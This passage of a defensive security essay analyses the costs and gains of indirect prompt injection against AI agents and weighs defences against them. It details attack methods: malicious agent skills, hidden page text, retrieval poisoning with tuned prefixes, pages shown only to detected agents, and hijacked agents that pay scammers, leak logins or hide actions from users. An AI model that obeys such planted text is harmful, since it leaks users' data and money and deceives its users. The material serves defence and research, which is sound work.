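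Deleting planted text forces an attacker to plant it again, which may take minutes. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills, observed that attackers often upload many at once and republish the same skill under new names or new authors. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380, and platforms removed all of them after the researchers reported them. A single actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the activity. Identifying that actor could stop more than half of it, but removing the skills doesn't reveal who the actor is.

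Penalties hurt most when the person planting the injection has a reputation to protect. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, July 2025) examined 18 papers on the preprint site arXiv that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers, some of them simple requests for a positive review. All 18 papers carried their authors' names. A researcher who gets caught can lose some of their reputation and a publication that took a year of work, while an anonymous commenter loses a free account.

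These prompts may not have achieved much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added one of them to papers and had GPT-4o review each paper five times. The model ignored the request to leave out negative points. It also gave high ratings without the prompt, so the test couldn't show that the request for a positive review worked. A conference that punishes hidden prompts is therefore mostly punishing the attempt. This helps the defender, because the conference can punish an author even when the prompt fails and never has to prove that it worked. An attacker who posts a bond, by contrast, loses it only if the recipient notices the harm.

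Outsiders can check only the public versions of papers. Lin notes that authors could include a prompt while a paper is under review and remove it before publication, and submission systems aren't open to the public. The conference holds every submitted file, so it can check those files for prompts.

Punishing a named author also makes a false accusation more harmful, so somebody has to review each case. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes that three language models screen papers for a journal, with any suspected injection going straight to a human editor. The models can't reject a paper on their own unless the author agreed to that beforehand. A false alarm would then take some of the editor's time and delay the paper.

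Marketplaces could use the same approach on sellers, whose identities they need in order to pay them. Suppose agents read a product listing 10,000 times, and a planted sentence earns the headphone maker 2 cents per reading, or $200 in total. If the marketplace finds one such sentence in ten and a ban would cost the maker $5,000, planting the sentence has an expected cost of $500 and isn't worth it. The marketplace would have to be sure who wrote the sentence, though. If it banned any product promoted by a hidden sentence in the reviews, a seller could get a rival banned by planting a sentence that praises the rival's headphones.

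### Sites and accounts that escape the charge

All of these charges depend on a host, and nobody can charge people for writing on their own sites. Site owners planted about four in five of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. A hosting company or registrar can close a site that runs an obvious scam, but it has little reason to act against a shop whose page asks AI assistants to recommend its headphones. Even if one host did, the shop could move to another. Search engines can rank the page lower, which makes agents less likely to find the text but doesn't stop the owner from planting it.

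Stolen accounts get around identity checks in the other channels. A colleague's mailbox is on the exemption list, so an attacker who uses it pays no postage and posts no bond. A five-year-old developer account passes any age rule, and an established contributor's account can start the repository agent. Attackers can also get these accounts through planted texts. Credentials taken from a GitHub agent, for example, may let an attacker plant the next text under the victim's name, so each successful attack could make the next identity check easier to pass.

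### How to tell whether a charge works

A registry that wants to know whether planting has become harder should measure the money, accounts and time an attacker needs to plant one more text. With the host's permission, testers can measure this by planting harmless marked texts in the way an attacker would. The number of texts a scanner blocks is a poor measure because it rises when attackers upload more, when the scanner catches more malicious texts, and when it wrongly blocks more harmless ones. Before a new rule, publishing another ClawHub skill from an existing account took only the time needed to prepare a file. If testers still need only that time afterwards, the rule hasn't made it harder to plant another skill, however many uploads it has blocked.

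The tester should also record how long each copy survives, because deletion lowers the number of readings. Suppose agents read a planted comment ten times a day. If it stays up for 100 days, it gets 1,000 readings and earns the $3 scam an expected 18 cents. If moderators delete it after two days, it earns about a third of a cent. A script that posts comments for a tenth of a cent each would still make a profit, so the host also has to measure how soon the same text comes back under another name. On ClawHub, the padded skill was still downloadable in mid-May, which gives a starting figure of at least six weeks after public disclosure. If the next such skill is removed within a day of its disclosure and its author needs a week to publish it again, the author will lose a week of downloads, which a few seconds spent adding filler can't recover.

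The host should keep the same records for honest users, such as how long a new publisher waits for a first listing and how many bans the host reverses on appeal. A rule is badly targeted if it delays honest users by a week but attackers, who keep a stock of old accounts, by only an hour.

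## Adding cost between planting and reading

A copy that survives moderation gains the attacker nothing until an agent retrieves it. The agent's operator controls retrieval by choosing which search the agent uses, which sites it may open and which parts of a page reach the model. Operators can change these settings without a host's permission, so they can also defend against people who plant text on their own sites, where nobody else can raise the cost of planting.

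### Reaching the top five

Many agents find documents by similarity search. An embedding model turns each document and the user's question into lists of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The system then gives the agent the few documents whose lists are closest to the question's. Chang and colleagues tested whether a malicious text could get into the top five. They took 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, picked 100 ordinary questions for each, and added one malicious text per question.

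The instructions alone were never retrieved, so the researchers put a short string of words in front of them. Software chooses the words by trying many candidates and keeping those that bring the whole text closest to one particular question. The attacker has to pay to use the embedding model but doesn't need to see its internals or the collection. The $0.21 per question given earlier is the price with models from OpenAI and Voyage AI, and one from Alibaba costs up to $0.76.

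On seven of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough to put the text in the top five almost every time. On the two hardest, about 15 tokens put it there for more than 80% of questions.

The size of the collection made no clear difference. The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, since a planted text has to beat the fifth-best of them. In a biomedical collection where the attack never failed, the fifth-best document's similarity to the question averaged 0.64, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a collection of web passages, it averaged about 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed.

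A company can make use of this by keeping good documents on the questions its staff often ask. It can also pass the model three documents instead of five, so that a planted text has to outrank the third-best document, though the model then has less to work from. Neither measure is dependable. When Chang and colleagues planted single emails in Enron's email archive, on subjects that already had many genuine messages, the tuned text reached the top five nearly every time.

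The attack transferred badly between some embedding models. A text tuned on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached the top five for only 10% of questions when the search used OpenAI's model. A text tuned on OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across the eight models in the test. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore helps a little, but an attacker could spend a total of $1.18 to tune one text for each of the three commercial models, then plant all three. A private model that outsiders can't query would be a bigger obstacle. The researchers who found EchoLeak faced one in Copilot and got around it with a single long email that covered many office topics.

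In the $3 scam, each reading earns the attacker 0.018 cents, so spending $0.21 on tuning adds about 1,170 readings to the break-even point. Those readings must all come from agents working on the same question or a close variant. The expense would matter little to the thief who expects $5 from one reading.

A free alternative is to copy the expected question into the planted text. Agents often rewrite a question before they search, which weakens this trick. In one of the email tests, text containing the copied question reached the top five 56% of the time, while the tuned text reached it every time.

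Three simple defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording the user's question before searching lowered the attack's reach by less than 10% in most collections, and tuning the planted text against several wordings at once restored it. A filter for unnatural language flagged the tuned texts until a simple change made them score as more natural than the genuine documents. Randomly masking some words had almost no effect.

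Chang and colleagues didn't test hybrid search, which also matches keywords, or reranking, in which a second model reorders the results. They think either might weaken the attack. An operator who already has one of these should test it before paying for anything more elaborate.

### How web ranking helps, and how attackers fake it

All of these tests used similarity search on fixed collections. Commercial web search engines rank pages whose owners compete for the top positions, so ranking also depends on links from other sites and the domain's record, and tricks such as hidden text are penalised. It is usually hard to get a new page with the right words but no links ranked above established ones.

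Attackers can buy or fake much of this. Google's spam policies for web search list the usual methods, which include paying for links, exchanging them, generating them with software and leaving them in forum comments. People also buy expired domains to exploit the old site's reputation, for example by putting casino pages on a former elementary school's domain.

Attackers can also take advantage of another site's good record by posting there. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on its domain. Its policy against publishing content on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking exempts forums, comment sections and press-release services. A planted comment can therefore benefit from its host's ranking without breaking that policy.

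Both of the campaigns that Zscaler described in 2026 tried to raise their pages' search ranking before trying to influence an agent. The scammers behind the fake Python library filled the page's code with keywords about installing the library and fixing its errors. Because they had invented the library, the page had no genuine documentation to compete with, so it faced the same weak competition that made retrieval easy in the laboratory. But few people search for a library that doesn't exist unless something else, such as one of the scammers' GitHub repositories, prompts them to.

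The imitators of DeBank picked a name that people do search for, but they had to compete with the real company. They filled the page's title and metadata with phrases such as "DeBank Login" and listed the company's real address as the publisher in JSON-LD, a format site owners use to describe their pages to search engines.

### The search engines' rules on text aimed at AI

Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* describes a rule Microsoft introduced in 2024 that forbids site owners from putting prompt injections on their pages for the language models Bing uses. Sites that break the rule can be demoted or delisted. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in February 2026, expanding the rule from a brief mention to a full section that also covers Copilot. The new section on keyword stuffing covers text written to trigger AI citations.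 Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* reports a milder penalty, reduced eligibility as a source for AI answers.

Google followed on 15 May 2026, stating that its existing spam policies also apply to AI answers in Google Search (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*). *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) connects the change to a BBC investigation that found misleading pages could sway Google's AI summaries and other chatbots. The definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". That can cover false claims as well as instructions, so it is broader than prompt injection, but it will be harder to enforce because most advertising copy is meant to influence whoever reads it.

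The headphone maker has more to lose under these rules than the scammer does. Suppose the planted sentence earns the maker $200 from 10,000 agent reads before Google notices it, and a month out of the search results would cost the maker $2,500. Planting the sentence then loses money on average if the chance of that penalty is above 8%. A scammer who gets caught loses a $10 domain and whatever they spent on links.

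Delisting a page also protects only agents that find it through Google's search results. An agent that follows a link in an email or a repository's documentation reaches the page whether or not Google has delisted it.

### Limiting the sites an agent may open

The strictest setting lets the agent read only sites on an approved list. The agent then never reads a page on a scammer's new domain, however well the text is written. For an agent that looks up a company's own manuals or checks one bank's rates, the list can be short and the user loses little. The headphone shopper would lose a lot, because the best price may be at a small shop that nobody listed, and the most candid review may be on a hobbyist's blog.

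A list of domains doesn't identify who wrote the individual pages. GitHub would be on any programmer's list, and the scammers kept ten repositories there. The operator could list particular sections or projects instead of whole domains, but would then have to update the list much more often.

A lighter version lists only the addresses where a mistake would be expensive, such as banks, wallets and payment services, and leaves the rest of the web open. Zscaler's test supports this, since no model accepted the fake DeBank site when it could compare that site with the real one. Someone has to keep the addresses current, and the list doesn't help with a fake shop that isn't copying a real business.

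Operators can also raise the price of a usable site by setting a reputation threshold, for example by refusing domains that are less than a year old or have few links from elsewhere. If a domain with a good record costs $500 instead of $10, the $3 scam needs about 2.8 million readings instead of 55,600 to recover the cost. The threshold also excludes new businesses and independent writers, and it doesn't stop an established company from promoting its own products. It also fails when an attacker breaks into an old site. Google warns that hackers sometimes add text that search engines can read but the site's owner is unlikely to notice.

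### Showing the model only what a person would see

About half of the planted texts Khodayari and colleagues found (7,887 of 15,387) were in HTTP headers, and another 674 were in comments in the page's code. Ordinary users never see either, so an operator can drop both and lose almost nothing.

Text in the body of the page is harder to sort, because software has to work out what appears on the screen. The researchers loaded each page in a browser, waited 30 seconds for it to finish, and checked the size, colour and position of the planted text. The table lists the most common hiding methods they found, and one text can count in several rows. The last column gives legitimate uses of each method that a crude filter would also remove.

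| How the text was hidden | Planted texts | Hosts | Honest uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour too close to the background | 2,397 | 54 | Pale captions and small print |
| Covered by another part of the page | 1,860 | 37 | Text under a menu or cookie notice |
| Outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 | 131 | Slideshows |
| Extremely small lettering | 1,358 | 11 | Few |
| An element with almost no width or height | 851 | 27 | Labels for blind readers |
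| Marked as not displayed | 281 | 18 | Tabs and fold-out sections |

A filter that removes only elements marked as not displayed is the easiest to build, but it would miss most of these texts. A filter that tests for colour, position and overlap needs a real browser, which takes longer and uses more computing than extracting the words. It can also remove things the user needs. Shops often put a product's specifications or returns policy in a fold-out section, and Google expressly permits such sections. An agent could open each one as a person would, though this would take more steps per page.

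The filter also does nothing about visible text, which people may not read. An attacker can put a sentence in ordinary black type near the end of a long page of terms and conditions.

### Keeping the structure of the page

Models followed planted text less often when they received the page's code instead of only its text, but the longer input costs more and some models could not handle it. If the code marks where the article ends and the comments begin, the operator's software can also remove the comments or label them as strangers' writing before the model reads the page. Sites mark these sections in different ways, so a rule written for one site may fail on another.

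Structured data can help an attacker too. The fake Python site repeated its demand for $3 in JSON-LD, and Zscaler's researchers suspect that agents give such fields more weight than running text, though they say this varies between agents. Honest shops use the same format for prices and stock levels. An operator could pass on a JSON-LD field only when it agrees with the visible page. This check would have caught the DeBank imitator's false claim about its publisher if the agent had also compared the two addresses. It wouldn't have removed the $3 demand, because the scammers also showed the payment options to human visitors.

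### Refusing strangers' text by default

This setting would help most with email. If Copilot had ignored messages from unknown senders until the user had opened and accepted them, its searches would not have included the email in EchoLeak. The thief who expects $5 from one email would first have to persuade a person to accept it, a step the agent had let them skip.

The user loses help with the messages they know least about. Recruiters and shops get applications and enquiries from strangers all day. If people have to accept dozens of messages, many will stop looking closely, and a malicious email that looks like routine business will get through with the others. An attacker can also write from a colleague's or supplier's hijacked account.

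On the web, the operator could filter out reviews, comments and forum posts. But users often want those, and strangers write nearly everything on a job board or marketplace. A sensible compromise might be to let the agent read strangers' text only when the user asks for it, as the headphone shopper does by asking for reviews. A planted review could then influence a comparison of headphones, but it wouldn't reach an agent updating the shopper's calendar.

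### Why visible text costs more on other people's pages

When operators remove hidden text, an attacker has to write an instruction where people can see it for an agent to read it. If it is on somebody else's page, a moderator is then more likely to delete it. If a hidden instruction lasts 100 days but a visible one lasts only two, the attacker has to post the visible version 50 times for agents to read it as often. At 33 cents of labour per post, that costs about $17 instead of 33 cents.

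The extra cost is smaller if the attacker posts by script, and smaller still if the comment doesn't look suspicious. A false claim about battery life may stay in a list of reviews for years, while a visible sentence addressed to AI assistants will stand out.

Site owners decide what gets deleted from their own pages. The headphone maker may be embarrassed if customers notice a request to AI assistants, so it has some reason to word the request as ordinary sales copy. A scammer whose site exists only for agents has no such reason. Since most planted texts on the web are on their authors' own sites, an operator who removes hidden text will make planting harder for only a minority of authors, though that minority includes people who use hosts with large audiences.

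### Pages that only agents receive

A site owner can avoid even the embarrassment of human visitors seeing the malicious text. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a site that examines each visitor and sends a different page to those it identifies as AI agents. Because people don't get that page, the malicious text can be in plain view, and a filter for hidden text finds nothing to remove. The text may also tell the agent to finish the user's task as usual, so that nobody investigates.

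Sites can recognise an agent in several ways. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares the timing of visitors' requests, how their software sets up its connection, and how they move around a page. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies which model is behind a browsing agent. An attacker who knows the model can send it the text most likely to work, or a page designed to make it waste tokens, while every other visitor gets normal content. An auditor who checks the page with another model may see nothing wrong.

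Serving different pages to different visitors requires control of a server, so a commenter or a job advertiser can't do it. A site owner can, and mainly has to write the code once. Besides getting past filters, this gives researchers' crawlers and other companies' agents the clean page, so defenders have fewer chances to find the template and the attacker can use it for longer.

Google's cloaking policy covers sites that show search engines and users different content to manipulate rankings. It doesn't cover a site that shows Google and people the same clean page but gives a shopping agent a different one, although Google's broader policies against malicious practices may apply.

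An operator can fetch the page a second time with an ordinary browser on a different connection, and give the model only the text that appears in both versions. Every page takes two visits, and the agent loses whatever legitimately differs between them, such as a price for the user's region. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since some sites already send misleading content to detected bots to stop them copying. The method also fails if the site recognises the second visitor as well, and on pages behind a login, where a second visit would need the user's account.

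### Counting the copies that agents read

The operator can test whether any of these settings work by planting harmless texts, each with its own code, and giving the agent ordinary tasks. The operator then records the share of planted texts whose code appears in the model's input. The agent's answers are a poor guide because a model may read a text and ignore it.

In Saxton's small test with the fake council page, four of his six instructions (67%) reached a model. If his tools had passed on only what a visitor could see, only the visible note would have got through (17%). That average would hide the fact that a site owner can use the visible note for free. It makes more sense to report the share of instructions that reach a model separately for each channel and each way of placing the text.

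Some of the test copies must be ones that the search would find with no defence in place. Ordinary malicious text scored zero in Chang and colleagues' tests with no protection switched on, so an operator who planted only such text would think a useless filter worked perfectly. The operator knows its own embedding model, so it can tune the test copies for it, which an attacker may not be able to do. The testers should also be free to adapt their text once they see the filter, since rewording questions looked mildly useful as a defence until the researchers tuned their text against it.

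At least one test page should show its code only to visitors that look like the operator's agent, to check whether the second fetch catches it. The number of trials also matters, because even if none of 100 test copies gets through, the true share that does could still be about 3%, far too high for a mail assistant with access to login credentials.

The operator should run the same tasks with the setting on and off, and count the useful sources that disappear when it is on. Suppose a setting cuts the share of planted comments that agents read from 60% to 6%. An attacker then needs to plant ten times as many comments to get the same number read. If the setting also removes half of the reviews that shoppers rely on, the operator may prefer to let the agent read the reviews and limit what it can do afterwards.

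## Removing the gain when a text is obeyed

By the time an agent reads a planted text, the operator can no longer raise the cost of planting it. The operator can still make the agent less likely to obey the text, or limit what the attacker gains if the agent does. Companies often describe both defences as raising the attacker's costs, as Google does for Gemini, but they reduce the attacker's gain, since a text that fails costs its author nothing extra.

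### When denying the gain is enough

In the profit formula, n(R × s × v − c) − F, a charge raises c, while a denial lowers the success rate s or the payoff v. Because s and v appear only as a product, halving either one has the same effect on the attacker's average earnings.

A thief who emails people whose agents can reach a login worth $500 spends $0.00008 per message at the bulk price, so one more email is profitable as long as more than one in about 6 million succeeds. A developer would need millions of trials to show that a model was that resistant. A thief who already has a working text therefore has no reason to stop just because the success rate falls.

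A thief who must first spend $10,000 on the text is easier to discourage. To break even, the thief needs 2,000 readings at a 1% success rate, 10,000 at 0.2%, and 200,000 at 0.01%. If only 5,000 people have a login worth stealing, the thief may not break even at the lower rates.

If ordinary software prevents the agent from sending the login to a stranger, the thief's payoff, s × v, is zero no matter how persuasive the text is or how many copies the thief sends.

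### Training models to ignore planted commands

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants could see the conversation their text would appear in and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. In nearly all scenarios, the agent also had to hide the action from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

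That 0.5% is a poor value for s in the formula because it averages over every failed draft. When the researchers reran a sample of the successful texts, those that had worked on Claude and GPT models worked on the same models again at least half the time. The 0.5% therefore mostly reflects how long an attacker has to search, which is part of F. If each attempt takes two minutes of someone's time at $10 an hour, finding a text that works costs about $67 for Opus 4.5 and about $4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

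Outside a competition, attackers rarely know the conversation. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test closer to this situation, in which automated attackers write an email that must make an agent send out private details from conversations the attackers have never seen. Google considers this harder. A finished text would probably succeed less than half the time under those conditions.

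Training one model well doesn't protect the users of others. The 44 sampled texts that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker who beats the strongest model needs little extra work to beat the weaker ones. Texts that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts built around a pretend simulation. Together, they succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

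Developers have released stronger models since. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, which ran the competition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model withstood GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface.

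| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, model alone | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
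| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |

Rows are comparable only if they come from the same test and allow the same number of attempts. Sol's 20.0% and 3.77% are for the same model under two kinds of attack. The setting matters as much as the number of attempts, since the same Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

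Astra's rate is one-eighteenth of Sol's. But OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so the improvement may be smaller against an attacker who works differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages measure attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in a live product.

The most impressive figure is for browser agents, where attackers failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even so, if attacks truly succeeded in about 2% of scenarios, a test of this size would show no successes about one time in 14. In December, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's view that some attacks on AI browsers were likely to persist. Opus 5 is evidence that developers can make them much rarer, but rare successes can be enough for a thief with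 a $500 target.

### Filters on what goes in and what comes out

An operator can also run software that checks the model's input for planted instructions or its output for signs of theft. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an attacker then has to fool both the agent's model and the detector. They don't expect this to stop every attack, since most detectors are models that can also be fooled.

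Safeguards of this kind vary a lot in quality. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the chance of a breach within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. An operator who buys a filter should ask how it performed against repeated attacks.

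A filter on output can be simpler, because it doesn't have to decide whether a passage is malicious. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, and Google says the image trick in EchoLeak therefore doesn't apply to it. The planted text may still take over Gemini's answer, but it can't use that method to get data out. Gemini also redacts links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as unsafe, though an attacker can get around that check with a new address that Google hasn't yet seen.

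### Permissions and approval

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a strict rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering a harmful action. A simple way to come close to this is to have the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads anything, then switch off the others. An agent that summarises bug reports, for example, doesn't need the key that publishes the project's software. Without the key, the agent can still write a misleading summary, but an attacker can't use it to steal the key.

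This is somewhat less convenient for the user. Someone who wants an agent to read a bug report, fix the bug and publish the result in one go will have to split the job or publish the result themselves. The maintainer also has to find out what the agent can already reach, which is harder than it sounds when credentials are held in the surrounding program, as they were for GitHub's Copilot Agent.

Where a job does need a risky power, the operator can ask a person to approve each use. Gemini, for example, asks before it deletes calendar events. Approval lowers s by the share of bad requests that people refuse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so that share depends on how often the agent asks. Somebody who approves 200 requests a day at five seconds each probably reads few of them properly, while somebody who sees two a week may read both.

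The software that carries out the action should fill in the approval request, with the real recipient, the amount and the page the agent had just read. The competition's participants beat models by getting them to act and then give the user an innocent summary, so a request in the agent's own words may be just as misleading. Even with those details shown, a $3 licence fee looks reasonable to a developer who needs a licence.

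### Limits on where data can go

Google's test counts an attack as successful only when private details reach an address the attacker controls. Stealing data requires such an address, so an operator can let the agent send messages only to people the user has named or already corresponds with. Even a completely hijacked agent then can't send the data to the attacker.

The attacks on Copilot and on GitHub's agent got around limits like this because each list of permitted destinations included a service that an attacker could use to extract data. For Copilot it was a Teams service, and for GitHub's agent it was GitHub itself. A list of company names is therefore too coarse. A repository agent needs a narrower rule, such as "write only to this project's private review queue", although maintainers then lose automatic public replies, which newcomers find useful.

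### Why a spending cap leaves room for small thefts

A spending cap removes the large payoffs. An agent limited to $20 a day can't lose $5,000 to the PayPal request that both Unit 42 and Forcepoint found, but it can still pay $3 for a fake licence. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that requests of $1 to $5 may also be too small to trigger fraud alerts or make the user suspicious.

The cap limits what each user loses, but the attacker cares about the total. If 1,000 agents each pay $3, the attacker collects $3,000, and no user has lost enough to make a lengthy complaint worthwhile. If the cap were lowered to $1, the attacker would ask for less and reach three times as many agents to collect the same amount. The lower cap would also block almost all of the purchases users want their agents to make.

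Asking the user to approve an agent's first payment to any recipient would do more, since the scam needs only one payment from each victim. The user would rarely be asked if the agent mostly buys from the same few shops. The headphone shopper may buy from a shop the agent has never used, which would add one confirmation to a $100 purchase.

A payment service can see patterns that no single user can. For example, it could notice a thousand agents with different owners each paying $3 to the same week-old merchant, even though each payment looks ordinary on its own. The service could hold the money for some days while it checks. This would also delay payments to honest new merchants with a popular, cheap product.

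### Agents that plan before they read

Training and filters are meant to help a model notice a planted command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that limit what the command can do if it goes unnoticed.

| Design | How it works | What a planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the text never reaches the model |
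| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | What goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | The answer for that one document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | The values the reading model extracts |
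| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | The values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Text in the query's results; the design targets injections in the request itself |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines several of these. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an outside text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it, and the interpreter stores the result as a variable. The privileged model never reads that result. The interpreter also labels each value with its source and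 who may read it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model tidy up the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. One entry is an invitation from a stranger, with planted instructions to forward the user's files. The quarantined model may obey them, but it can only produce text for the email. The boss would then get an odd message, but the files would not be forwarded.

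A request to send a report to whatever address a supplier gave in their last email is harder to protect, because the recipient comes from outside text and a planted instruction could swap it. The interpreter checks its rules before each tool call and can block the email if the report's label doesn't list the new address among its readers. Separating the two models without the labels would not have stopped this attack, because the attack doesn't change the plan.

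*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, the public test environment, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to systems in which several agents pass work to one another. Two hundred reworded copies of an attack may eventually beat a well-trained model that resists most of them, but they can't add a payment to a program that was complete before the agent opened the page. The attacker would have to find a mistake in the rules or the interpreter, as Aim Labs did with Copilot's safeguards.

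But someone has to write those rules, and rules that are too loose still allow the theft. Many useful jobs also can't be planned in advance. A coding agent that hits an error reads the documentation and then decides what to try, so its next step depends on outside text by design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on today's kind of model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

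None of the six designs does much to prevent promotion. In a comparison of three headphones, map-reduce would have a model read each product page separately, so the maker of the third pair could no longer affect how the agent rates the other two. But it could still inflate its own score, which is all it wants to do. A trading agent is similarly vulnerable to forged news, because its owner wants outside text to influence what it buys.

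### The banks behind spam

An operator can protect only its own agents. To disrupt every copy of a scam, a defender must target something all the copies depend on, and researchers found such a shared dependency in email spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and identified those leading to shops that sold medicines, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders to see who shipped the goods and which banks took the money.

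The 76 purchases for which the receiving bank could be identified went through only 13 banks. Three of those banks handled over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume.

The spammers' other suppliers were easy to replace. Domain names cost under $1 each in bulk, and a host that ignored complaints could cost as little as $30 a month. But opening a bank account to accept card payments took days or weeks of checks, and even the middlemen who advertised fast accounts needed at least five days and held back part of the money. Four months later, the researchers ordered again from the main sellers. Many had changed banks, but the new orders revealed only one bank the researchers hadn't already seen.

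Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain online card payments to a list of banks that spammers use. A few undercover purchases would keep the list current, and the American banks could update it faster than a spammer could open a new account. The researchers didn't test the idea, and they expected political difficulties, since the sales may be legal where the receiving banks are. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and that a significant part of spam didn't sell anything directly.

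### Payment accounts and drop addresses

The closest match to those banks is the account that receives card payments from agents. Zscaler's researchers report that the fake Python site used a checkout link from the payment company Stripe. Stripe could close the account, which would stop card payments on all ten of the scammer's sites if they share it. To open a new account, the scammer would have to pass the checks again, probably under another name.

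The same site also accepted cryptocurrency, about 0.0012 ether sent to a fixed address. No bank controls such an address and a new one is free, so blocking known addresses would achieve little. The payment can only be stopped by the software that holds the agent's wallet. That software could refuse to pay anyone the user hasn't approved, but this would remove much of the appeal of letting an agent spend on its own.

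Addresses that receive stolen data are more like the spammers' domains, because a thief can register another domain for $10 or use a free account on a well-known service. Operators can't keep up by blocking them one by one, so they do better to let an agent send data only to a short list of approved places.

When an injection promotes a product, the money goes through the usual shop rather than to a hidden payee. The headphone maker gets paid as always, and only a marketplace willing to punish it can take that money away.

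### Making a failure cost something

A planted text that fails today usually still has a chance of working tomorrow, unless the failure leads someone to block the wording. In that case, as in the $3 scam, the attacker has to recover the template's fixed cost before the block.

For the thief with the $500 logins and a 1% success rate, a block after 1,000 readings leaves ten successes, worth $5,000, or half of the $10,000 the text cost. If better training also cuts the success rate to 0.2%, the thief gets two successes, worth $1,000. Without the block, the thief could still make the same amount despite the better training, but it would take five times as long. Lower success rates therefore reduce an attacker's gain most when the text is short-lived.

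Someone first has to record the failure. In Khodayari and colleagues' summarising test, the two commercial models pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of runs. If only the user sees that remark, defenders learn nothing from it. An operator could save the page, its address and the actions the agent attempted, and send them to whoever maintains the filters. The log should come from the software and not from the agent's account, because a successful attack may have included an instruction to keep quiet. Access to logs of private email needs to be limited.

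Within one company, the next steps can be quick. Gavish describes how Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, reproduces each one and removes duplicates. While a configuration change blocks the original wording, software generates variants of the attack, which Google uses to retrain its detectors and the Gemini models. Google needs the variants because an attacker can reword a blocked text for almost nothing.

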